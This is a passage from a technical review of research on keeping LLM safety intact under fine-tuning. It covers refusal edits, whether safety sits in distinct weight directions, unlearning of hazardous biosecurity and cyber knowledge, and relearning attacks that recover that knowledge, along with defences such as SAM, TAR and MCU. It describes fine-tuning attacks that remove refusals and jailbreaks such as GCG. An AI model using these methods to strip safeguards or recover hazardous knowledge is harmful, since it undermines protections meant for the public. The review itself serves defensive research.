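Changes in other layers can also undo an edit's effect, as they can with edited facts. The persistence study measured only the edited output matrices and didn't trace how the edits lost their effect in its models. Its authors suspect that reapplying the same edit wouldn't work, because the recovered refusal may no longer depend on the old direction, but they didn't test this.

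### What this says about edits that install refusal

The weight measurements probably carry over to edits that install refusal, which change the same kind of matrix in much the same way. Finding a refusal edit intact after fine-tuning is therefore no evidence that it still works. Only testing the model's answers can show that.

The 69% average loss doesn't carry over to installed refusal. That edit suppressed behavior the models had already learned in safety training, and the supervised data contained examples of that behavior. A refusal edit in a safety-trained model works in the same direction as the model's earlier training, so the same data would probably reinforce it. An edit that restores refusal to an uncensored model is closer to the case in the study, because it works against the model's recent training. Fine-tuning on compliant answers might bring compliance back just as easily,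 but the study tested neither kind of refusal edit.

The brevity edit is the study's nearest equivalent to strengthening refusal, but its results are harder to interpret. The researchers did not measure brevity in unedited models after the supervised training, so the training itself may have shortened the Llama models' answers. They attribute the loss of an edit's effect to training data that opposes the edit, and say their data contained little that opposed brevity. Yet SOLAR lost the whole effect and Qwen3 lost most of it. Qwen3's answers were so short to begin with, however, that its loss amounted to about 10 tokens.

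### Is there a separate safety component?

If safety occupied a few directions that the model used for nothing else, developers could freeze or strengthen those directions without harming other abilities. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. As in LoX, they took the strongest directions of the difference in weights between the base model and the safety-trained one. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained model on mathematics or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new update along those directions.

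Directions specific to safety should carry much of the harmful update and little of the mathematical one. Measured by size, they carried about the same share of both, and no more than random directions did. That share had an outsized effect on behavior, however. The table, calculated from the published scores, shows how much of the full effect of fine-tuning remained when the researchers kept either the strongest quarter of the directions or a random quarter:

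| Model | Accuracy gain, strongest | Accuracy gain, random | Added harmfulness, strongest | Added harmfulness, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 17% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35% | 13% | 39% | 24% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the strongest directions amplify useful and harmful learning equally. Their figures are better evidence that these directions amplify both than that they do so equally. On average, choosing the strongest directions instead of random ones added about 10 points to the share of the accuracy gain and 21 points to the share of the harmfulness. The accuracy figures are rough because the paper rounds them to whole percentage points, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen gained only seven points.

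In another experiment, they fine-tuned on mathematics mixed with 20% harmful examples and removed the part of the update along the safety directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did accuracy, and they found no way to remove the harmfulness without losing accuracy.

They also compared the main directions of different updates directly. If the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors along the main directions of two updates, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are their numbers, the overlap is

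$$\frac{\|Q_1^{\top}Q_2\|^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)},$$

which is 0 for perpendicular sets and 1 for identical ones. The safety and harmful updates were never the most similar pair, although they change safety in opposite ways. The mathematical and harmful updates overlapped more. When the researchers did the safety training themselves, using only safe answers, its update overlapped most with the mathematical one.

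These results make a cleanly separate safety component unlikely, at least among the directions Ponkshe and colleagues examined. Freezing shared directions would hold back useful learning, and strengthening them would change more than refusal, as LoX's loss of helpfulness suggests. LoX can still work, because the directions it strengthens only need to make refusal harder to remove and can also serve other purposes. Ponkshe and colleagues also didn't test as few directions as LoX uses. Their smallest setting was 1% of the total, or about 40 directions in a matrix where LoX uses six.

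Some of the evidence for safety subspaces concerns their size rather than whether they are separate from other abilities. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that training on refusals changes the weights in only a few directions, and that a single refusal example captures most of them, but those directions could also serve other purposes. Zhou and colleagues make the stronger claim that LSSF's safety directions are independent of general ability. They found that strengthening these directions left scores on other tests nearly unchanged, but this doesn't rule out overlap.

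### Protecting safety without a clean separation

The best reply accepts that safety is spread across many weights and changes the coordinates used to describe them. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, call their method WSR-Tune. It runs harmful requests with refusals through the model, collects the inputs $H$ to each matrix, and finds their main directions $U$:

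$$HH^{\top}=U\Sigma U^{\top}, \qquad \tilde W = WU.$$

It then freezes the entries of $\tilde W$ that most affect the model's error on refusals, and fine-tunes the rest.

Whether freezing a weight protects an output can depend on the choice of coordinates. Suppose a row of weights is $(3,4)$ and harmful prompts produce the input $(0.6,0.8)$, so the output is 5. If only the second weight is frozen, training can still lower the output to 2 by changing the first weight to −2. In coordinates aligned with the input, the row becomes $(5,0)$ and the input becomes $(1,0)$. Freezing the first weight then protects the output, while training can still change the second.

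Kim and colleagues compared freezing some of the original weights with freezing part of the model in the new coordinates, using a safety-trained Llama 2 7B. They averaged scores over four kinds of attack, with lower scores meaning a safer model. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 53.8. Freezing 10% of the original weights lowered this to 34.0, and freezing half of them lowered it to 18.4. Freezing 10% in the new coordinates gave 14.7. Freezing a small part of the model can therefore protect much of its safety even if no directions are exclusive to safety.

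Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, doubt that fixed directions are enough. They argue that even if fine-tuning starts out perpendicular to the directions on which safety depends, the curvature of the new task's error can bend its path toward them. Under their assumptions, movement along those directions grows at least as fast as the square of training time $t$, and the safety loss as the square of that movement:

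$$\text{safety loss} \gtrsim \lambda\gamma^2t^4.$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how sharply safety depends on the directions, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the path bends. Doubling the training time multiplies this lower bound by 16, but the result covers only the early part of unconstrained training. WSR-Tune blocks movement along its frozen coordinates at every step, so it would fail in this way only if safety came to depend on other coordinates as the rest of the model changed.

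*CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) instead corrects a LoRA update after training, and treats the safety directions as only a rough guide. It keeps the part of the update that fits the directions on both the input and output sides. It divides each of the other parts by $1+\lambda_b$, where $\lambda_b$ is roughly that part's squared size relative to the kept part's. A part with the same squared size as the kept part shrinks by half, and one with three times the squared size shrinks to a quarter.

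Marchenko Breneur and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on 19,000 harmless examples and 1,000 unsafe ones. In Llama 3.2 3B, this raised attack success from 2.7% to 60.6% and the instruction-following score from 73.6% to 83.0%. Their correction then lowered attack success to 1.7% and the instruction-following score to 79.2%, removing all the added harm and about 40% of the added skill. In Gemma 3 4B, it removed the harm with no loss of skill. This is a better trade-off than Ponkshe and colleagues' results suggest, although Marchenko Breneur and colleagues used a list of refusal phrases to decide which answers counted as safe. They cite the earlier work on overlap and do not guarantee that their directions isolate safety.

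WSR-Tune and CSULoRA both depend on the cooperation of whoever fine-tunes the model. LoX doesn't, so of the three, only it could help against someone who downloads an open-weight model and tries to remove its refusals.

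## Unlearning hazardous knowledge and the tests that recover it

Refusal edits leave a model's knowledge in place, whereas unlearning is meant to remove it. Ideally, the unlearned model would behave like one trained on everything except the forget set, which is the goal in *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024). Retraining a language model from scratch usually costs too much, so practical methods train the finished model a little further on proxy objectives.

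### Gradient difference and NPO

Gradient difference works on $P_\theta(y\mid x)$, the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$. Written with these probabilities, the loss given earlier becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

In the forget term, $\log P$ has no lower limit, and the push on the weights doesn't fade as an answer becomes less likely. The derivative of $\log P$ with respect to the answer's score (the number the model converts into a probability) is $1-P$, which rises from 0.36 when the answer's probability is 64% to 0.99 when it is 1%. Training can therefore keep changing the weights long after the model has stopped giving the answer. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting breakdown catastrophic collapse. An example is Xu and colleagues' Yi-6B, which lost the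 knowledge it was meant to keep along with the knowledge it was meant to forget.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes the push fade. It borrows its form from DPO, but it trains only on answers to avoid and has no preferred ones. With $P_0$ for the original model's probabilities, it minimizes

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{P_\theta(y\mid x)}{P_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

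Its gradient is the gradient of the forget term above, multiplied for each answer by

$$w=\frac{2P_\theta^{\beta}}{P_\theta^{\beta}+P_0^{\beta}}.$$

If $\beta$ is 0.5 and the original model gave an answer with a probability of 64%, the multiplier starts at 1, drops to 0.22 when the probability reaches 1%, and falls to 0.025 at 0.01%. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues prove that without this multiplier the weights drift from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while with it they drift only logarithmically.

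TOFU is a benchmark of 200 invented authors whose biographies the model first learns through fine-tuning. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, NPO with a retain term was the only method to pass the benchmark's test of forgetting while preserving most of the model's general ability. The test statistically compares the model's outputs with those of a model that was never trained on the forgotten authors, so a model can pass without matching the other internally.

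Both objectives also lower the probability of specific wordings of particular answers. Probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering one raises others. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* that with NPO, some of that probability goes to paraphrases of the forgotten answer.

### RMU

RMU ignores the answers and works on the activations of one layer. It chooses a random direction $u$ at the start and keeps it fixed. With $h(x)$ for the layer's activations on a text $x$, and $h_0(x)$ for the original model's, it minimizes

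$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\|h(x)-c\,u\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\|h(x)-h_0(x)\|^2.$$

The first term moves the activations for every hazardous text toward the same meaningless vector, whose length depends on $c$. The second keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) describes the resulting model as very sensitive to keywords, with activations distorted for every token after a hazardous concept appears in a prompt.

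*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) explains why this makes the answers wrong. The later layers receive something close to noise, so the scores of the possible next words become more random and the model loses confidence in the right one. The paper also found that RMU works less well in middle and later layers. Activations tend to be larger there, and training fails to converge when their magnitude exceeds that of the target vector. Adaptive RMU, the paper's variant, scales the target to the size of the activations.

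### Why low scores don't require erasure

Gradient difference and NPO reward any change that makes the forgotten answers unlikely, and RMU rewards any change that scrambles one layer's activations. None of these objectives requires changing the weights that hold the knowledge.

A model with two neurons shows the problem (the numbers are invented). Both neurons have an activation of 1, and the score for the forgotten answer is the sum of their weights. Neuron 1 holds the fact with a weight of 4, and neuron 2 has a weight of 0. Unlearning has to bring the score down to 0:

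| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Erased | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Result of gradient steps | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The last three rows have the same objective value, because the objective depends only on the score. Both neurons affect the score equally, so gradient steps change both weights equally, which erases half of the fact and hides the other half. If later training returns neuron 2 to 0, the score rises to 2 without anyone teaching the model the fact again. If neuron 2 suppresses many forgotten answers at once, retraining on a few of them can bring back the rest.

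RMU leaves much of the original network unchanged. Li and colleagues found that they needed to train only the target layer and the two before it. In a version of Zephyr-7B that Dang and colleagues analyzed, the target was layer 7. Training only layers 5 to 7 would leave more than 20 later layers with their original weights and any knowledge stored there, but those layers would no longer receive the inputs that used to bring it out.

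### WMDP and the first evidence of removal

The questions in the WMDP benchmark cover knowledge that leads to, is close to or forms part of dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues chose this indirect approach so that they could publish the test without helping attackers. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question, and the team removed any that experts flagged as sensitive. Low accuracy suggests that a model lacks the background for serious misuse, but a model with high accuracy may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

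One version of the WMDP paper describes a close relative of RMU called CUT. Instead of a random direction, it uses the difference between the activations for "You are a novice at" a hazardous topic and "You are an expert at" it. In the table, 25% is the accuracy expected from guessing, and MMLU measures general knowledge:

| Model | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
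| Zephyr-7B with CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B with CUT | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

Overall MMLU accuracy dropped only slightly, but it fell sharply in two subjects closely related to the targeted knowledge, introductory virology and computer security. Accuracy on college biology and computer science held up. Li and colleagues didn't try to unlearn the chemistry questions because they doubted that the safety benefit would justify the damage to general ability.

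They gave two reasons to think the knowledge was gone. First, linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict the right answer from a model's activations, did only slightly better than chance. Second, they ran the GCG attack on one prompt from each field. It soon succeeded against the original Yi-34B but produced only gibberish from the unlearned version.

Neither result shows that the knowledge is gone from the weights. A method that scrambles activations will defeat a probe that reads them, even if the weights still hold the knowledge. Deeb and Roger make this point about RMU. The failure of an automated attack on two prompts is also weak evidence that other attacks would fail, and Deeb and Roger note that other researchers have jailbroken RMU models with handwritten prompts.

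### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger start from a stricter definition of removal. Take the year in which the World Health Organization was founded, which was 1948. If it had been 1949, the original model's weights would have been slightly different. Unlearning has removed the fact only if the unlearned weights would be no different in any predictable way. With $\theta$ for the original weights, $U(\theta)$ for the unlearned ones and $Y$ for the answer, the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer must be zero:

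$$I\big(U(\theta);Y\big)=0.$$

Nobody can measure this directly in a large model, so Deeb and Roger use the retraining test described earlier. They divide facts that can't be inferred from one another into five groups, apply unlearning to all five, retrain the model on four and test it on the fifth. As a control, they retrain and test the original model in the same way.

One set of facts is the dates of 20th-century events. Learning that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone work out that *Pac-Man* came out in 1980. If retraining on the first date brings back the second, the second must still have been in the weights. Retraining can do this because unlearning suppressed both dates, probably in much the same way, and undoing the suppression for one also weakens it for the other.

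Some researchers instead measure how quickly the knowledge returns, but Deeb and Roger point out that there is no agreed speed at which learning counts as evidence of hidden knowledge. Testing with independent facts avoids this problem and allows much longer retraining.

The researchers also used MMLU subjects that have little in common, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, which they made by discarding about three quarters of the biosecurity and cybersecurity questions, leaving 785. They applied unlearning to plain sentences but retrained and tested the model on multiple-choice questions, because unlearning a fact should remove it in every format.

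They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Gradient difference and RMU greatly reduced accuracy, while training on wrong answers reduced it less. Retraining then restored accuracy on the held-out facts to at least 88% of the original model's, for every method and every set of facts from pretraining. This 2024 result also held broadly for the Zephyr-7B model that Li and colleagues had unlearned with RMU and published, which regained most of its lost accuracy.

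The 88% slightly overstates how much knowledge was left because it includes lucky guesses. For a hypothetical original model that scored 65%, correcting for guessing would lower the 88% to about 80%.

To test whether the retain term prevents the methods from unlearning thoroughly, Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%. Accuracy on the forgotten dates still returned to a high level after retraining.

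### What a failed recovery would mean

A high score after this retraining is strong evidence that the knowledge was still there, but a low score is weaker evidence that it was gone, because retraining on some facts might not recover others if the unlearning method hid each in a different place. To test this, Deeb and Roger taught a model random birthdays with the second half of its layers frozen, then froze the first half and did the unlearning in the second, so the birthdays had to remain in the weights. The model also had to keep answering questions about other people's birthdays, which should have forced it to hide the facts one person at a time. Unlearning cut accuracy on the forgotten birthdays from 98% to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. The test can therefore detect some facts that were hidden individually, though hiding that isn't set up deliberately may work differently.

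The test also requires independent facts, so it doesn't work for a skill such as programming, where practice on one task helps with the next.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as erased, even if it remains in the weights, when no prompt, password or trigger brings it out while the weights stay the same. It puts RMU and NPO in this category, while accepting that light fine-tuning can restore some of the knowledge. This definition could suit a provider that keeps its weights private, but it is of little use to the publisher of an open-weight model. Even by this definition, RMU and NPO don't always succeed. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that recovery methods which add no new knowledge brought back facts after unlearning with either of them, often more easily when a question required several steps of reasoning. Shankar and colleagues, whose survey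 covers work up to mid-2026, conclude that no method they reviewed achieves true forgetting, meaning that the model matches one trained without the forget set.

### Facts added by fine-tuning are an easier test

Many unlearning experiments use invented facts, as TOFU does, because researchers then know exactly where the model learned them. Deeb and Roger found that this can make unlearning look better than it is. They fine-tuned a model on random birthdays, unlearned them and ran the same test. RMU's recovery rate was still high, but the rates for gradient difference and training on wrong answers were below 35%. Guessing gives 25% accuracy, so little knowledge seems to have returned with those two methods.

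The researchers suspect that fine-tuning adds facts in a shallow way that is easy to reverse, while pretraining embeds them more deeply. Their evidence comes from one dataset, and a mistake in an earlier version of it changed the result. Some names appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining did recover the facts. When the researchers fixed the mistake after a reviewer's question, most of the recovery disappeared for the same two methods. Whatever the reason, success on invented facts is poor evidence that a method can remove hazardous knowledge learned in pretraining.

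The same caution applies to the largest recent audit. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 398 published models that had been unlearned on TOFU with one of eight methods. They used a linear approximation of the later layers to estimate which words the activations in a middle layer point toward. Then they counted how often a forgotten name was among the top ten words but not in the model's answer. This happened more often in 85% of the models than in a model that had never learned about TOFU's fictional authors. The exception was NPO, where the share was 46%.

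Song and colleagues retrained a selection of these models on some forgotten authors and tested them on others, with the never-taught model as a control. The outcome depended on the settings as much as on the method. In gradient-difference models where a separate internal test indicated deep removal, only 2.5% of the held-out answers came back, against 80% where it indicated shallow removal. For RMU, the figures were 0% and 69.5%. The deep gradient-difference models kept their general ability, so they weren't broken. The RMU models may have been, since Song and colleagues give no general-ability score for them.

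Their measure predicted fairly well how fast a model would recover, but not which facts would return. They suggest that unlearning blocks a retrieval route shared by many facts, and that retraining on a few of those facts reopens it for all of them. This would also explain why the facts that Deeb and Roger held out of retraining returned.

### Neurons that suppress an answer

In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for the suppression inside the model. They compared five unlearning methods: gradient ascent (the forget term alone), gradient difference, DPO with a refusal as the preferred answer, NPO and RMU. Their main dataset, FaithUn, has 664 questions about real celebrities, so the models had learned the facts in pretraining. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, to unlearn 5% of the questions.

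They then retrained each model in two ways. Harmful retraining used a tenth or three tenths of the forget set, and the test covered the rest. Benign retraining used ordinary instructions that had nothing to do with the celebrities. The table gives the highest accuracy on forgotten questions during retraining, averaged over three runs. All the models started at 0%. The last row is Yang and colleagues' own method, SSIUU:

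| Method | Llama, harmful (10%) | Llama, harmful (30%) | Llama, benign | Qwen, harmful (10%) | Qwen, harmful (30%) | Qwen, benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68% | 73% | 17% | 53% | 67% | 64% |
| Gradient difference | 48% | 55% | 33% | 28% | 43% | 23% |
| DPO | 32% | 47% | 15% | 48% | 59% | 36% |
| NPO | 18% | 19% | 19% | 23% | 48% | 18% |
| RMU | 53% | 76% | 14% | 42% | 47% | 24% |
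| SSIUU | 15% | 14% | 13% | 5% | 29% | 13% |

The figures from Yang and colleagues don't support their conclusion that even benign retraining brings the knowledge back in most models. Each question had three possible answers, and accuracy started at 0% only because the researchers had left out questions that the unlearned model still got right. Fresh random guesses would be right about 33% of the time. Among the five existing methods, accuracy after benign retraining clearly exceeded that level only for gradient ascent in Qwen.

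The evidence from harmful retraining is stronger, with several scores well above 50%. But 5% of 664 questions is about 33, so one question changes a score by at least 3 points. There was also no control model that had never known the facts.

To trace the cause, the researchers estimated how much each neuron contributes to the forgotten answer. For a neuron with activation $h_i$, its influence is

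$$A_i=h_i\,\frac{\partial P(y\mid x)}{\partial h_i}.$$

A positive value means the neuron makes the answer more likely, and a negative value means it makes the answer less likely. Erasure should reduce the positive influences, but in most of the models the negative influences grew more than the positive ones shrank. In the two-neuron example, this corresponds to neuron 2 falling below zero while neuron 1 keeps some or all of its weight. Yang and colleagues call neurons like neuron 2 "spurious unlearning neurons". After unlearning with gradient difference, these neurons appeared mainly in the parts of the attention blocks that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, so they may suppress the answer by cutting the link between a person's name and the fact.

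The researchers also used activations from each layer to choose between the right answer and a random wrong one. Random guessing would be right half the time, but after unlearning with gradient difference, accuracy in some later layers was only about 20%. For accuracy to be this far below chance, the model must still contain information about which answer is right.

Harmful retraining also disturbed these influences. The correlation between their values before and after retraining was 0.73 for gradient ascent, which recovered the most in Llama, and 0.87 for NPO, which recovered much less. This fits the suppression account but doesn't prove that losing the suppressors caused the recovery. A more direct test would be to switch off only the suppressor neurons and check whether the answers return.

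Other studies point to different causes of recovery. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examined networks small enough to interpret neuron by neuron. Erased knowledge returned after unrelated fine-tuning, and the neurons changed by similar amounts whatever their role, so recovery in these networks didn't depend on a group of suppressor neurons. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes recovery to the syntax of the retraining data. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that standard RMU mainly changes the dominant directions of the activations, where changes are easy to reverse. More than one of these explanations could be right.

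### SSIUU: penalizing suppression

SSIUU (suppressing spurious unlearning neurons for robust unlearning) is gradient difference with an added penalty. At each training step $t$, it minimizes

$$L_{\text{GD}}+\lambda\sum_{i\in N}\big(A_i^{(t)}-A_i^{(t-1)}\big)^2,$$

where $N$ is the set of parameters with a negative influence on the forgotten answers. To save computation, it calculates the influence of each weight instead of each neuron. The penalty discourages training from strengthening the suppressors, so the answer's probability has to fall by weakening whatever supports it. In the two-neuron example, neuron 2 would stay close to 0 and neuron 1 would lose most of its weight. Because the penalty compares each step only with the one before, slow growth over many steps remains possible.

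After harmful retraining, Llama's accuracy was about 15% with SSIUU, compared with 48% to 55% with ordinary gradient difference. The model answered 85% of the other celebrity questions correctly after SSIUU, compared with 81% after gradient difference and 89% originally. Activations in the later layers no longer pointed away from the right answer and were close to the 50% expected from ignorance. The influences barely changed under retraining, with a correlation of 0.99.

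On TOFU, Yang and colleagues measured how much of the correct text appeared in the model's answers. After harmful retraining on a tenth of the forget set, the score was 32% with SSIUU and between 44% and 88% with the other methods. After benign retraining, SSIUU scored 21%, no better than gradient difference (21%) or RMU (20%). Mismatched answers already score about 20%, so there was little to prevent in that case.

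The comparison somewhat favors SSIUU because Yang and colleagues chose its $\lambda$ after testing several values against the same kinds of retraining, but took the rival methods' settings largely from earlier work. With the smallest $\lambda$ they tried on FaithUn, the model remained highly vulnerable. They tested only 3-billion-parameter models and small forget sets, and the extra calculation at every step could take a lot of computing power in much larger models.

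Training against an internal measure is also risky, because a model may learn to lower the measure without losing the knowledge. Song and colleagues saw this when they added a penalty on their measure of hidden knowledge. The measure fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of forgotten answers that returned after retraining rose from 28% to 39%. SSIUU trains directly for a drop in negative influence, so that drop is weak evidence of erasure. The lower recovery after harmful retraining is better evidence, because SSIUU doesn't train against that attack.

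## Attempts to make unlearning harder to reverse

SSIUU penalizes suppression so that less hidden knowledge remains for an attacker to recover. Another approach builds the attack into unlearning. Each training step simulates a change that an attacker might make, then adjusts the weights so that the model would still lack the forgotten knowledge afterwards. Write $F(\theta)$ for a forget objective that is low when a model with weights $\theta$ has forgotten, and $R(\theta)$ for its error on the retain set. The problem is then

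$$\min_\theta\ \Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} F(\theta+\delta)\Big]+\alpha R(\theta).$$

The inner maximization finds the change $\delta$, of size at most $\rho$, that restores the most knowledge. The outer minimization finds weights from which even that change restores little. Solving the inner problem fully would require a complete attack at every step, so practical methods approximate it.

### SAM: one step in the worst direction

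Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, use sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an older technique for helping models handle new data. It treats $F$ as a straight slope near the current weights. The worst change then points along the gradient:

$$\delta^*=\rho\,\frac{\nabla F(\theta)}{\|\nabla F(\theta)\|},\qquad F(\theta+\delta^*)\approx F(\theta)+\rho\,\|\nabla F(\theta)\|.$$

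SAM therefore favors weights around which the forget objective is flat. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that $\rho$ is 0.01. One set of weights has an objective of 1.0 and a gradient of length 50, and another has 1.2 and 10. Ordinary unlearning favors the first set because its objective is lower. SAM favors the second because its score is $1.2 + 0.01 \times 10 = 1.3$, while the first set's is $1.0 + 0.01 \times 50 = 1.5$. SAM requires one more gradient calculation on the forget set at each step.

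Fan and colleagues unlearned biosecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B and retrained the model on 20 to 60 samples of the forget set. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions, with MMLU measured before the attack:

| Method | Before attack | 20 samples | 60 samples | 20 samples, three passes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% | 44% |
| NPO with SAM | 26% | 30% | 55% | 41% | 42% |
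| Gradient difference | 27% | 55% | 64% | 64% | 43% |
| Gradient difference with SAM | 28% | 35% | 56% | 47% | 46% |
| RMU | 34% | 61% | 64% | 64% | 57% |
| RMU with SAM | 34% | 58% | 60% | 59% | 57% |

SAM nearly stopped the smallest attack on the NPO model, but 60 samples still restored most of the knowledge. If the original model scored 65.5%, as in Li and colleagues' tests, the NPO model regained about 73% of its lost accuracy with SAM and 94% without it. SAM helped RMU least. Fan and colleagues attribute RMU's weakness to the fact that it trains only layers 5 to 7, while an attacker can change every layer. Simulating changes to layers 1 to 7 worked better than simulating changes to just the three trained layers.

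The size of the simulated change, $\rho$, also matters. In a test of forgetting text from the Harry Potter books, a $\rho$ of 0.01 lowered a word-for-word recall score after relearning from 67.5 to 58.4, while 0.001 did not improve it. A $\rho$ of 0.1 lowered recall further, to 53.0, but the model's score on knowledge it was meant to retain fell from 34.7 to 23.9.

### TAR: simulating the whole attack

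TAR (tampering attack resistance) replaces SAM's single step with real fine-tuning. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first unlearn the hazardous knowledge by pushing the model's activations on hazardous text toward random vectors. They then run 750 rounds of further training. Each round runs a 64-step fine-tuning attack, measures the attacked model's predictions on hazardous text, and uses the result to update the weights from before the attack:

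$$\min_\theta\ \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{A}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(A(\theta))\big]+L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

Here $A(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack $A$, and $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attacked model still fails on hazardous text. Calculating exactly how $A(\theta)$ depends on $\theta$ would take too much computation, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift. It computes the gradient at the shifted weights and applies it to the original ones, as SAM does.

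The results depended heavily on the choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to make the attacker's prediction error large, the error rose sharply in the first few attack steps and then fell quickly. Maximizing entropy, which spreads the model's predictions evenly over all possible next tokens, worked better and eventually blocked the simulated attack at every step.

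Simulating attacks takes far more computation than SAM. At 64 steps per round, 750 rounds require 48,000 simulated attack steps, whereas Fan and colleagues' NPO runs with SAM took 125 training steps in total. Tamirisa and colleagues used eight 80-gigabyte GPUs for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

They then attacked the model in up to 26 ways, mostly with 500 steps of fine-tuning. In the table, the RMU and TAR columns show hazardous-question accuracy before the attacks and on average after them. The last column shows accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects without TAR and with it:

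| Field | No unlearning | RMU | TAR | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 31.2% → 64.9% | 28.1% → 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% → 46.0% | 28.4% → 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% → 42.2% | 23.6% → 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

These attacks are much harder to withstand than Fan and colleagues', and TAR resisted them far better than RMU did. But TAR lowered general accuracy by 10.6 points on average, and its protection depends on which attacks the training simulated. An early version failed against fine-tuning on harmless data followed by hazardous data, which brought accuracy on hazardous questions back to 58.7%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a short version of that attack to the simulations, it restored accuracy to only 29.7%. TAR remained less reliable against LoRA-style fine-tuning and some learning rates that the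 simulations hadn't included. At 1,000 steps, the outcome varied with the order of the training data.

When TAR withstands an attack, the attacked model's general accuracy is also low. Tamirisa and colleagues find this acceptable because it leaves the attacker with a poor model. But the same could happen to an honest user whose training data happens to include some of the forgotten material. Training on economics texts did not cause this problem. It raised accuracy on economics by 5 points and on biosecurity questions by only 2.

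TAR was less effective at preserving refusal. After harmful fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% without it. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score before the attacks from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### Unlearning along minor components

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, published in May 2026, changes which directions in the activations unlearning acts on, instead of simulating an attack. It applies principal component analysis to Llama 3.1 8B's activations on the forget set to find the directions in which they vary most. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed the activations along these components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Unlearning changed the activations little along the many minor components, but relearning reversed a much smaller share of that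 change.

The proposed explanation is that the dominant components carry what related texts have in common, so training on any of those texts pushes the activations back in the same way. Minor components differ from text to text, so the pushes tend to cancel. Under a simplified, linear model of training, the share of the change that relearning reverses along component $k$ after $T$ steps is roughly

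$$1-e^{-c\sigma_k^2T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the component and $c$ depends on the training settings. If $c\sigma_k^2$ were 0.1 for a dominant component and 0.001 for a minor one, 30 steps would reverse 95% of the first change and 3% of the second.

The method, minor component unlearning (MCU), hides the dominant components from the forget objective. Before computing the objective, it removes the average activation's direction $v_0$ and the strongest $K-1$ components from the activation $h$:

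$$P(h)=h-\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\langle h,v_k\rangle v_k.$$

It can do this with RMU or with MLP Breaking, an objective that makes an MLP's new outputs perpendicular to its old ones. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that an old output is $(10,1)$, with the dominant component first. Ordinary MLP Breaking could change it to $(-0.1,1)$, which is perpendicular to the old output even though the second number is the same. Relearning then only has to restore the first number. If the objective leaves out the first number, training has to change the second.

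The researchers put MCU through Deeb and Roger's retraining test. They also combined it with CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations), an earlier method that filters common directions out of the weight updates. Scores are the average probability the model gives to the right answer, before and after relearning:

| Method | Cybersecurity | Biosecurity | Dates of events |
|---|---|---|---|
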